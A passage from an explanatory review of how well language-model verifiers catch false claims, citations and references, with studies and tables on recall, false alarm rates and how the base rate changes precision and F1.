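The models caught 93–100% of the easy errors and 74–93% of the medium ones. On hard errors, recall fell to 37–61% for court opinions and 52–83% for briefs. In the table, which covers some of the models, "caught" is recall on hard errors and "false alarms" is the share of unaltered citations that the model flagged.

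| Model | Opinions: caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: caught | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 12% | 77% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 16% | 64% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 60% | 13% | 82% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 8% | 65% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 54% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 83% | 12% |

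Some of these differences seem to come from the threshold each model uses for flagging a citation. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the fewest valid citations of all 14 configurations and also caught the fewest hard errors. But thresholds can't explain all of the differences. On briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught slightly more hard errors than GPT-4o with less than a quarter of the false alarms, so it was better at telling good citations from bad ones. Increased reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 catch more errors without raising its false alarm rate.

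The test measures whether the cited source supports a claim, which is different from whether the claim is true. A lawyer can state the law correctly but cite the wrong page. A model that accepts that citation has missed an error, but it hasn't accepted a false claim.

Verma assumed that every altered citation was wrong and every original one was right. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each dataset and, on average, agreed with these labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. If 12% of the altered citations in opinions were acceptable, the real recall of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning would be about 66% instead of 60%, so wrong labels can't account for most of the misses. If an original citation was itself a mistake, a model that flagged it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

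Many of the misses were plain errors. Most of the hard examples contain a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appear nowhere on the cited page. In one, the statement quotes a court on the need to analyze statements in context, but the altered citation leads to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that isn't there.

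Verma then wrote a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words and to check the specific page. Recall on hard errors rose for every model on both datasets, and so did false alarms. For court opinions, GPT-4.1's recall on hard errors rose from 38% to 66%, and its false alarm rate rose from 11% to 23%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15 percentage points of recall while its false alarm rate rose by one point, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 19 points while its false alarm rate rose by almost 25. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more skeptical without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash better than Claude Opus 4.6, though without scores for each citation it is hard to tell whether a model became better at detecting errors or only changed its threshold for flagging them.

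### Judges that reject good citations

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found that eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaned toward rejecting claims. They generated a long report on 25 topics, including calculus and penguins, and planted errors in it. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite. Each model received a claim and the text of the cited web page and decided whether the page supported the claim.

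The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations, such as a fact credited to the wrong person, and almost all of the claims whose meaning had been reversed. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations with a reference label of "supported".

The models at the two ends of that range show the same trade-off as in the other tests. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported citations, and its F1 score implies that it accepted about 14% of the unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the supported citations but accepted only about 2% of the unsupported ones. Their F1 scores for supported citations, 0.67 and 0.65, are too close to reveal this difference.

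The evidence comes from a single report, in which only 18.4% of the citations, or about 115, were supported. A panel of six models proposed the labels, and a person reviewed them all. Two of the eight judges were also on the panel, which may have improved their scores. The errors were also planted, which may have made them easier to find.

### Which set-ups lean which way

Verifiers that judge claims from memory tend to accept them. Even the most cautious of the six that Zheng and colleagues tested accepted 41% of unsupported claims on the human-labeled set. The search pipelines built on GPT-4.1 share this tendency, but less strongly. On the machine-labeled set, they accepted more than half of the unsupported claims and flagged less than a fifth of the supported ones.

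Verifiers that check a claim against a supplied passage can be strict or lenient, depending on how much support they require. DeBERTa-NLI is the strictest example. Leung and colleagues also gave the judges in their test strict instructions to count any missing or unverifiable fact as unsupported. AttrScore-3B was lenient because of its developers' threshold and the chosen prompt.

Whether a verifier leans toward accepting or rejecting claims also depends on the errors in the test. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning flagged 16% of the valid citations. It missed only 0.4% of the easy errors but 51.5% of the hard ones. With the same prompt, it would therefore lean toward rejection on a test made up of easy errors and strongly toward acceptance on a test made up of hard ones.

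## Why false claims get past verifiers

Some errors are harder to detect than others, as Verma's altered citations showed, and models that are better at solving problems tend to make errors that are harder to detect.

### Stronger generators make less visible errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve the same problems and then judge their own and each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems covered math, college-level knowledge and reasoning about short texts.

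The verifiers' recall on wrong solutions fell as the generators got better at solving the problems. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed this pattern in all three subjects. They usually accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and this share was somewhat higher when the generator was strong.

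To rule out the possibility that recall dropped because strong models fail mostly on hard problems, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and drew one wrong solution per generator for each problem. Wrong labels could still explain part of the drop, because a strong model makes few errors, so correct solutions that the answer checker misread could make up a larger share of those marked wrong. But for mislabeling alone to reduce recall from 68% to 17%, at least three quarters of the Qwen3-32B solutions marked wrong would have to be correct.

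Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak generators make more surface errors. A weak generator often contradicts itself, and a verifier can detect that without having the answer. A strong generator may omit a case early on, but its later steps follow from the earlier ones, so the solution reads like a correct one.

To test this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Better generators made fewer of these errors. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since GPT-4.1-mini may also have missed more errors in the more polished solutions. A more direct test would take one generator's wrong solutions and compare how often verifiers catch those with and without these errors.

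In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among stronger models. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators, most with graduate degrees in math or a related field, labeled each of the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. When the same three models acted as verifiers, each most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator.

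This comparison is less controlled than the one by Zhou and colleagues, because it isn't limited to problems that all three generators got wrong. The annotators also marked a step as wrong whenever it built on an earlier mistake. A verifier that spots the first mistake can flag all the steps that depend on it, so a generator with long runs of wrong steps may look easier to check. The ranking also only roughly follows the generators' strength. GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Gemini's errors were the hardest for both models to catch.

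The strength of the verifier made a large difference too. The table shows six of the 29 verifiers that Pandit and colleagues tested.

| Verifier | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 2% |

The weaker verifiers accepted almost every step, so they missed far more errors but did not raise more false alarms. Some of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only a single input. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

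Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B catch more wrong steps. The published scores imply that it caught about 45% of them at its lowest reasoning setting and 62% at its highest. But a stronger verifier doesn't always help much. When Zhou and colleagues used verifiers to filter solutions from strong generators, GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than the small Qwen2.5-7B did.

The surface-error explanation applies less well to single factual claims. "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1899" contains no reasoning steps that could contradict each other, so a verifier can catch the error only if it has learned the correct year during training or retrieves it from a source.

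### Verifiers that work out their own answer

Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the generator's. A verifier that does this accepts a wrong solution when it makes the same mistake as the generator, and rejects a correct one when it makes a mistake the generator avoided.

A verifier that judges solutions by comparing them with its own answer can do worse than chance when that answer is wrong. Suppose a question has three options, the correct answer is A, and the verifier chooses B. It accepts solutions that end in B and rejects the rest. If the wrong solutions are split evenly between B and C, it catches half of them but accepts none of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 50% on their hardest text-reasoning problems.

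They tested the mechanism only for false alarms, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the explanations GPT-4o wrote when judging correct solutions. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own working in 39.1% of the false alarms. How often a shared mistake leads to a false acceptance remains unmeasured.

Shared mistakes should be most common when a model checks its own work, but the evidence for this is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own olympiad solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

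Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write news stories from prompts with false premises, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They extracted claims from the stories by hand and asked both models to check them. GPT-4o misjudged 4.7% of the claims from its own stories and 1.4% of those from GLM-4's. GLM-4 misjudged 2.3% of the claims from its own stories and 1.7% of those from GPT-4o's, a difference too small to mean much.

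### Missing and misleading evidence

A verifier can also go wrong because of the evidence it receives. The AVeriTeC test described earlier included a run with the same prompt but no evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 judged 51 of the 63 claims correctly (81%) in that run, compared with 24 (38%) when it was given retrieved passages and 55 (87%) when it was given the dataset's own evidence.

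The retrieved passages must have caused the drop, since only the evidence changed. Good evidence added just four correct verdicts, perhaps because AVeriTeC takes its claims from fact-checking websites and the model had seen many of the published verdicts in training. On the climate claims, which came from social media, accuracy was 69% from the claim alone, only nine points higher than with retrieved passages.

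The paper does not report whether the 39 errors with retrieved passages were acceptances or rejections. Most AVeriTeC claims are false, so if the sample is typical, some of these errors must be false claims that the model didn't call false. But the model could also label a false claim "not enough information", which counted as an error even though the model hadn't accepted the claim. The experiment shows that poor evidence causes errors, but not that it causes false acceptances.

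Retrieved passages help on some datasets and hurt on others. On AVeriTeC, they raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 percentage points and that of the 70B version by 6.8. On the climate claims from social media, they lowered accuracy by 24.4 points for the 8B model and 19.4 for the 70B. A mediocre search probably helps less and does more harm when the model can already judge most claims from memory.

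Yao and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately. They had GPT-4o check the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with up to five search results per claim. GPT-4o could decline to give a verdict.

| Outcome | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 143 (87%) | 112 (68%) | 206 (39%) | 381 (72%) |
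| Wrong verdict | 4 (2%) | 24 (15%) | 29 (5%) | 68 (13%) |
| No verdict | 18 (11%) | 29 (18%) | 297 (56%) | 83 (16%) |

With search, GPT-4o correctly identified almost twice as many false claims as it did without search. But it also wrongly accepted more than twice as many false claims and wrongly rejected six times as many true ones. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing.

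Many verifiers must either accept or flag each claim, so their false acceptance rate depends on how they treat undecided claims. If GPT-4o had accepted every claim it couldn't decide on, its false acceptance rate would have been 61% without search and 28% with it. If it had flagged them all, the rate would have been 5% without search and 13% with it, and the false alarm rate would have risen from 13% to 32%. Whether search reduces false acceptances therefore also depends on how the verifier treats undecided claims.

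GPT-4o often gave a verdict even when the search returned nothing. It judged 74 of the 114 claims with no search results and got 64 of them right. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model took the lack of results as a sign that the claim was false. Calling such claims false works well in a set where three quarters of the claims are false, but it would lead to many false alarms on true claims that few websites mention.

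### The question and the missing facts

A verifier can follow its prompt exactly and still accept a false claim. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied an assistant that answers questions about a historical archive using a search tool. The tool's output left out important limits. For example, it could report "Found 20 document(s)" when the archive held 4,772 matches and the tool had returned only the first 20. If the assistant then says the archive contains exactly 20 such documents, its answer is false but matches the tool's output.

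Jeffries took 46 false answers of this kind and had two models from other companies judge each one. He asked them either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct, and gave them either the tool's output alone or the output plus the missing facts. The table shows how many of the 92 verdicts in each condition accepted the false answer.

| Question | Tool output only | Output and missing facts |
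|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 (96%) | 56 (61%) |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 (98%) | 0 (0%) |

Asking the models whether the answer was correct, rather than whether the tool's output supported it, made no real difference on its own, because nothing in the output revealed the error. Adding the facts without changing the question helped in about a third of cases. A model that checks whether the tool's output supports an answer can reasonably ignore other information. The false acceptances disappeared only when the models had the facts and were also asked about correctness.

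Jeffries tested the cause directly by varying the question and the facts separately while keeping the answers the same. The test included no correct answers, so it doesn't show how many true claims the models would have flagged under the same conditions. The extra facts also exposed the errors directly, and in practice a verifier would first have to find those facts.

### Lopsided knowledge

When GPT-4o checked the news claims from memory, it judged 87% of the true claims correctly but only 39% of the false ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that true statements are more common in training data, so models recognize them more easily. But most of the gap comes from claims GPT-4o couldn't judge, since it gave no verdict on 56% of the false claims and wrongly accepted only 5%. This imbalance in knowledge leads a verifier to accept false claims only if it accepts claims it can't judge.

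Other results fit this explanation. GPT-4o failed to reach a correct and well-reasoned verdict on 39% of the claims from national or international stories and 80% of those from local stories, which get less coverage. The models also tended to do better on stable facts, such as a tennis player's nationality, than on events. But Yao and colleagues did not measure how often the claims, or the facts that contradict them, appear in the training data. The local stories may also have contained a larger share of false claims, which would produce the same pattern.

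A model can usually reject a false claim from memory only if it has learned a true statement that rules the claim out. The opening year of the Eiffel Tower is well documented, so a model can reject 1899. But if a story includes a made-up free concert in a small town, there may be no statement anywhere that contradicts it.

Research on the internal activations of language models also suggests that recognizing a falsehood involves more than failing to recognize a truth. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of 16 open models. They added a third group of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false.

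Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that language models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, rather than as opposite ends of a single scale, as earlier work often assumed. They also found that models have a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false. A verifier with only two verdicts has to treat these statements as one or the other. The study examined how models represent statements, and it doesn't show that the asymmetry makes them accept false claims.

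### Bias toward answering "true"

Models may also favor the answer "true" or "yes" regardless of what they have learned. A researcher could test this directly by presenting each claim and its negation. If a model labels both true, it has a bias that missing knowledge can't fully explain. The researcher could also alternate between asking whether a claim is true and whether it is false. A bias toward "yes" would push the model toward accepting the claim under the first question and rejecting it under the second.

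Yao and colleagues didn't run such a test, but their counts offer some indirect evidence. The table covers only the claims on which a model gave a verdict.

| Verifier and source of the stories | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on its own stories | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4o on GLM-4's stories | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-4 on GPT-4o's stories | 5% | 3% |
| GLM-4 on its own stories | 4% | 5% |
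| GPT-4o on its own stories, with search | 15% | 18% |

Only the first row shows a clear lean toward "true", and that lean disappears when GPT-4o can search. Without search, the percentages for true claims are each based on no more than five errors. Because the models could decline to answer, the results don't show which verdict they would have chosen if forced to pick one.

The weak verifiers in Hard2Verify look much more biased toward answering "correct", but they may just be failing to find mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones, and an unbiased verifier that looked for mistakes but usually couldn't find them would produce the same numbers.

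Llama 3.1 70B, a closely related model, erred in the opposite direction on a different task, checking claims about climate science from the ClimateFEVER dataset. It labeled more than 85% of the claims as refuted, although fewer than 20% were. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* attributes this to a tendency to treat any climate claim as false. A universal bias toward "true" can't explain this result, so any bias must depend at least partly on the topic and the task.

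Verifiers may lean toward accepting in some tasks and flagging in others because their default depends on what they look for. A verifier that looks for mistakes in a solution and finds none would naturally accept it, while one that looks for proof that something exists and finds none would naturally flag it. None of these experiments tests this idea directly, but it fits the way models check references.

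### Why verifiers flag unfamiliar but real items

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models can tell real academic references from invented or incorrect ones, given only details such as the title, authors and venue. Most models flagged too many real papers published after their training data ended. A model that relies on memory can't tell a new paper from an invented one, because neither was in its training data.

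Reminding the models of the cutoff date in the prompt reduced these false alarms, mostly because the models answered "uncertain" more often. Kim and colleagues leave uncertain verdicts out of the false alarm rate, so the rate can fall without the models recognizing many more real papers. The reminder can help a model identify references that are too recent for it to judge, but it adds no information about them.

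The cutoff accounts for only some of the false alarms. Almost all the real references in the main test dated from 2021 to 2023, yet the false alarm rate ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro also caught only 48% of the bad references, compared with 91% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But differences in how readily the models flag references can't fully explain the false alarms, because Claude Opus 4.7 caught about as many bad references as DeepSeek-V3.2 while flagging only 15% of the real ones.

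GPT-5.1 raised more false alarms when it could search databases, although access to them should help with papers that a model doesn't remember. With up to five lookups per reference, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, and its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match, even though a real paper may be missing from one database and listed in another.

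## How the base rate changes precision, F1 and accuracy

Recall and the false alarm rate describe how a verifier performs on claims already known to be true or false. Someone reading a flag knows the verdict but not whether the claim is false. How likely it is to be false depends on the base rate as well as on the verifier.

### What a flag is worth

The formula for precision given earlier comes from Bayes' rule, which turns one kind of probability into the other. With base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false alarm rate $A$, a share $bR$ of all claims are false and flagged, and a share $(1-b)A$ are true and flagged. Every flag belongs to one of these two groups, so

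$$\text{precision of flags} = P(\text{false} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)A}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example verifier, with 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, when it checks 10,000 claims.

| Base rate | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Precision of flags | False claims missed | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 500 | 88% | 1,500 | 25% |
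| 20% | 1,400 | 800 | 64% | 600 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 350 | 950 | 27% | 150 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 70 | 990 | 7% | 30 | 0.3% |

The verifier is the same in every row. When the base rate drops from 20% to 1%, there are far fewer false claims to catch and slightly more true claims to flag by mistake, so false alarms greatly outnumber correct flags.

The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{R}{A} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

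For this verifier $R/A$ is 7, so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by seven. At a base rate of 20%, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 7:4. At 1%, it raises them from 1:99 to 7:99. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if $R/A$ is larger than the number of true claims per false claim, so at a 1% base rate, a verifier with 70% recall would need a false alarm rate below about 0.7%.

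Accepted claims become more reliable as the base rate falls, but mostly because fewer claims are false to begin with. In every row, the odds that a claim is false fall to a third of their original value when the verifier accepts it. At a 1% base rate, 99.7% of accepted claims are true, but so are 99% of all claims, so the 99.7% figure reveals little about the verifier.

### Which measures change

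The next table gives other common measures for the same verifier. Cohen's kappa measures how much the verdicts agree with the labels beyond chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Measure | 50% false | 20% false | 5% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| F1 for false claims | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| F1 for true claims | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
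| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Recall on false claims | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

As false claims become rarer, the verifier's accuracy rises even though its precision becomes very low, because it is better at accepting true claims than at catching false ones, and true claims make up a larger share of the total. When fewer than 12.5% of claims are false, a program that accepts every claim is more accurate than this verifier.

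F1 for false claims drops as they become rarer because it depends partly on precision. The verifier's F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.12, but the F1 of a program that flags every claim falls by a larger proportion, from 0.67 to 0.02. An F1 score therefore means little without the base rate or the score of such a program for comparison.

A change in base rate can also reverse the ranking of two verifiers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 model responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B found 47 and raised 69. Judge B had the higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%) and the higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45), while judge A had the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). If both judges kept their error rates, judge A would have the higher F1 at any base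 rate above about 11%.

Collot and colleagues consider judge A better and recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy. That suits their purpose of comparing how often different models break the rules. Someone who has to read every flag might disagree, since judge A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, regardless of how serious each error is or how common each kind of claim is. The paper's introduction mistakenly lists recall among the measures that depend on the base rate, though the paper later correctly treats sensitivity, another name for recall, as stable.

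The ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate either. It plots recall, which is measured only on false claims, against the false alarm rate, which is measured only on true ones, as the threshold changes. A detector can therefore have a high area under the curve (AUROC) even if most of its flags are wrong, as can happen when false claims are rare.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, for example, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on a small language model's internal activations to find the exact token (a word or piece of a word) where a hallucinated passage begins. Only 265 of the 10,985 tokens in the test set were such starting points, a base rate of 2.4%. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.93, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages precision over all levels of recall, was only 0.33 to 0.37. Random guessing would do far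 worse, with an area of 0.024.

One of these classifiers found 39% of the starting points, and 32% of its flags were right. There were about 40 ordinary tokens for every starting point, so these figures imply a false alarm rate of only about 2%. Because ordinary tokens were so much more common, those false alarms still made up about two thirds of its flags. The same arithmetic applies to checking claims, although these classifiers perform a different task.

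### A low F1 on false claims

F1 tends to be higher for the larger class, so when most claims are true, a lower F1 for false claims than for true ones doesn't show that a verifier accepts too many claims. In the OpenFactCheck results on FacTool-QA, FacTool with GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.53 for false claims and 0.72 for true ones. Yet it caught 84% of the false claims and accepted only 59% of the true ones, so it leaned toward flagging claims as false.

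Wang and colleagues report 56 false and 177 true claims in this set. The counts below follow from their published rates and reproduce both F1 scores.

| | FacTool flags | FacTool accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 47 | 9 | 56 |
| True claims | 73 | 104 | 177 |

The F1 score for either class can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct verdicts on that class}}{2 \times \text{correct verdicts on that class} + \text{all errors}}$$

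The F1 scores for true and false claims count the same 82 errors (9 misses and 73 false alarms), so the class with more correct verdicts has the higher F1. FacTool judged more true claims correctly (104) than false ones (47), mainly because the set contains three times as many true claims.

If half the claims were false and FacTool kept its error rates, it would correctly classify 84 of every 100 false claims and 59 of every 100 true ones. F1 would be about 0.75 for false claims and 0.67 for true ones, whereas the published F1 is higher for true claims. The two scores would be equal if about 41% of the claims were false.

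### Fabricated references

The effect is largest where errors are rare, as in the references of scientific papers. *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues' benchmark for checking such references, has 2,526 entries in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The genuine entries come mostly from machine-learning conferences. The bad ones cover 14 types of error, from an invented identifier to a title that differs from a real one by a word or two. Most are altered versions of real references. Others came from language models, were written by hand to evade detection, or had appeared in published papers.

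Of the 1,119 entries in the main set, 54% are bad. False alarm rates ranged from 4% to 70%. The lowest rate came from a program that only looks up each paper's DOI, its permanent identifier. The table shows precision on the main set, calculated from the published rates, and the precision Kim and colleagues calculated for a base rate of 2%.

| Verifier | Recall on bad references | False alarm rate | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% |
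|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 87% | 10.4% |
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 86% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 2.6% |

At a 2% base rate, the best language models find one bad reference for every 6 to 10 they flag. DeepSeek-V3.2 finds one for every 38 it flags, hardly better than flagging references at random, which would find one for every 50.

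The verifiers rank in the same order in both precision columns. Changing the base rate can't reorder them, because at any given base rate precision depends only on the ratio of a verifier's recall to its false-alarm rate. The DOI lookup has far fewer false alarms than Claude Opus 4.7 but ranks below it, because it catches so few bad references that its ratio is lower, which makes each of its flags weaker evidence.

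Gemini 2.5 Pro has high precision, but Claude Opus 4.7 may be a better choice for an editor who wants to catch more bad references. Among 10,000 references, 200 of them bad, Gemini would catch 95 and raise 490 false alarms, while Claude would catch 181 and raise about 1,500. An editor who switched from Gemini to Claude would have to check about 1,100 more flags to find 86 more bad references.

The 2% base rate is an estimate, and it is probably too high for outright fabrications in published papers. GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or 1.1%. The share of references that are fabricated must be much lower, because a paper has dozens of references and counts if even one is fabricated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give results for lower base rates. At a base rate of 0.5%, only 2.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be correct.

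Another audit found an even lower rate of fabricated references. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 among about 125.6 million references in biomedical papers, or roughly one in 31,000. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro would produce about 3,300 flags for each real fabrication. The audit must have missed some fabrications, because it counted a reference only if its identifier belonged to a different paper and its title was missing from the major databases.

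*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) searched 113,588 references from computing education papers for fabrications. Software flagged 1,278 references because their authors didn't match the publication record, and another 239 because no database had the title. People then narrowed these flags to 464 candidates and confirmed 30 fabrications, about one in 15 of the candidates and one in 50 of the flags.

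The software used a small language model only to split each reference into fields, so this wasn't a test of a language-model verifier. The count of 30 is also a minimum because the team checked unmatched references only if they cited a computing-education venue.

The base rate and the precision depend on what counts as an error. Many of the references that Denny and colleagues ruled out as fabrications did contain mistakes, such as a missing author. *HALLMARK* counts some references with such mistakes as bad, including real papers cited with the wrong venue. A journal that wanted to correct these too would face a higher base rate than the fabrication audits suggest, and would find more of the flags useful.

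### Errors in peer reviews

Flags on rare errors can be reliable. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess papers submitted to a conference. A review might misstate the paper, for example by asking why it sets a threshold at 0.5 when the threshold is actually 0.2. Lin and colleagues had a language model insert such errors into real reviews to make a large training and test set.

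They also collected 1,161 unaltered reviews from NeurIPS 2024. Two experts compared each review with its paper, without seeing any detector's output, and found that 20 reviews (1.7%) contained a factual error about the paper. The table shows how three detectors did on these reviews, with precision calculated from the published counts.

| Detector | Bad reviews caught | False alarms | False alarm rate | Precision of flags |
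|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 20/272 = 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 337 | 29.5% | 19/356 = 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 of 20 | 3 | 0.3% | 17/20 = 85% |

The set has 57 good reviews for every bad one, so a flag is more likely right than wrong only if recall is more than 57 times the false alarm rate. Recall is about 4.5 times the false alarm rate for the trained Qwen3-32B, so most of its flags are wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 raises so few false alarms that its ratio is over 300, and its flags are mostly right despite the low base rate. When bad reviews are this rare, precision depends heavily on the false alarm rate.

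Claude Opus 4.7 raised only three false alarms, so luck could have changed its precision a lot. Six more false alarms would have reduced it to 65%, still far above the other detectors. The same model flagged 15% of the genuine references in *HALLMARK*, but there it had to judge them without looking anything up, whereas a reviewer's statement can be compared with the paper itself.

The trained detector can still be useful at 7.4% precision. A person who read only the 272 flagged reviews would find all 20 bad ones and skip more than three quarters of the collection. But a conference that treated each flag as proof of a bad review would wrongly accuse 252 reviewers.

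Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they ran their trained detector on 13,803 reviews and inspected 200 of the flags by hand. Only 11 of the 200 (5.5%) were real errors. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers repeating an exaggerated claim from the paper they were reviewing.

### Why test sets make flags look better

On the artificial test reviews, the trained Qwen3-32B had a precision of 87%. The published scores imply that about half of these reviews contained an inserted error and that the model's false alarm rate was about 13%.

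The change in base rate accounts for nearly all of the drop in precision to 7.4%. If the detector had kept its 85% recall and 13% false alarm rate from the artificial test, its precision at a base rate of 1.7% would have been about 10%. The remaining few points come from the higher false alarm rate on real reviews, which outweighed the improvement in recall.

At a 1% base rate, researchers would have to label about 10,000 claims to find 100 false ones. A test set with 20% to 50% false claims gives a usable estimate of recall with much less labeling, but the precision measured on it applies only to inputs with the same share of false claims.

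In OpenFactCheck's three sets, between about 20% and 28% of the claims are false. When Wang and colleagues used FacTool with GPT-3.5 to check new answers from Llama 2 and GPT-4 to the same questions, it judged 89% to 94% of the claims true. This is only a rough guide to the real base rate, because FacTool makes mistakes. If the real base rate were 8%, the example verifier's precision would be 38%, compared with 70% on a set with a 25% base rate.

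A developer can predict precision in use by putting the recall and false alarm rate from the test into the formula, along with the expected base rate. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this approach on a detector that scans stock-index prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements. The detector isn't a language model, but they could compare its output with an official record.

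They ran it on three lists of dates. Every date on the first list had a real announcement, and precision was 100%. On the second list, 82% of the dates had one, and precision was 91%. On the third, only 10.5% had one, and precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third list, whereas averaging the first two results would have given 95.5%.

The formula follows from the definitions, so the experiment tested whether the false alarm rate stayed about the same. The rate was 31% on the second list and 35% on the third, close to the 36% that Huang and colleagues had calculated from the detector's design. Recall varied more, from 90% on the first list to about two thirds on the others, and the prediction used each list's own recall.

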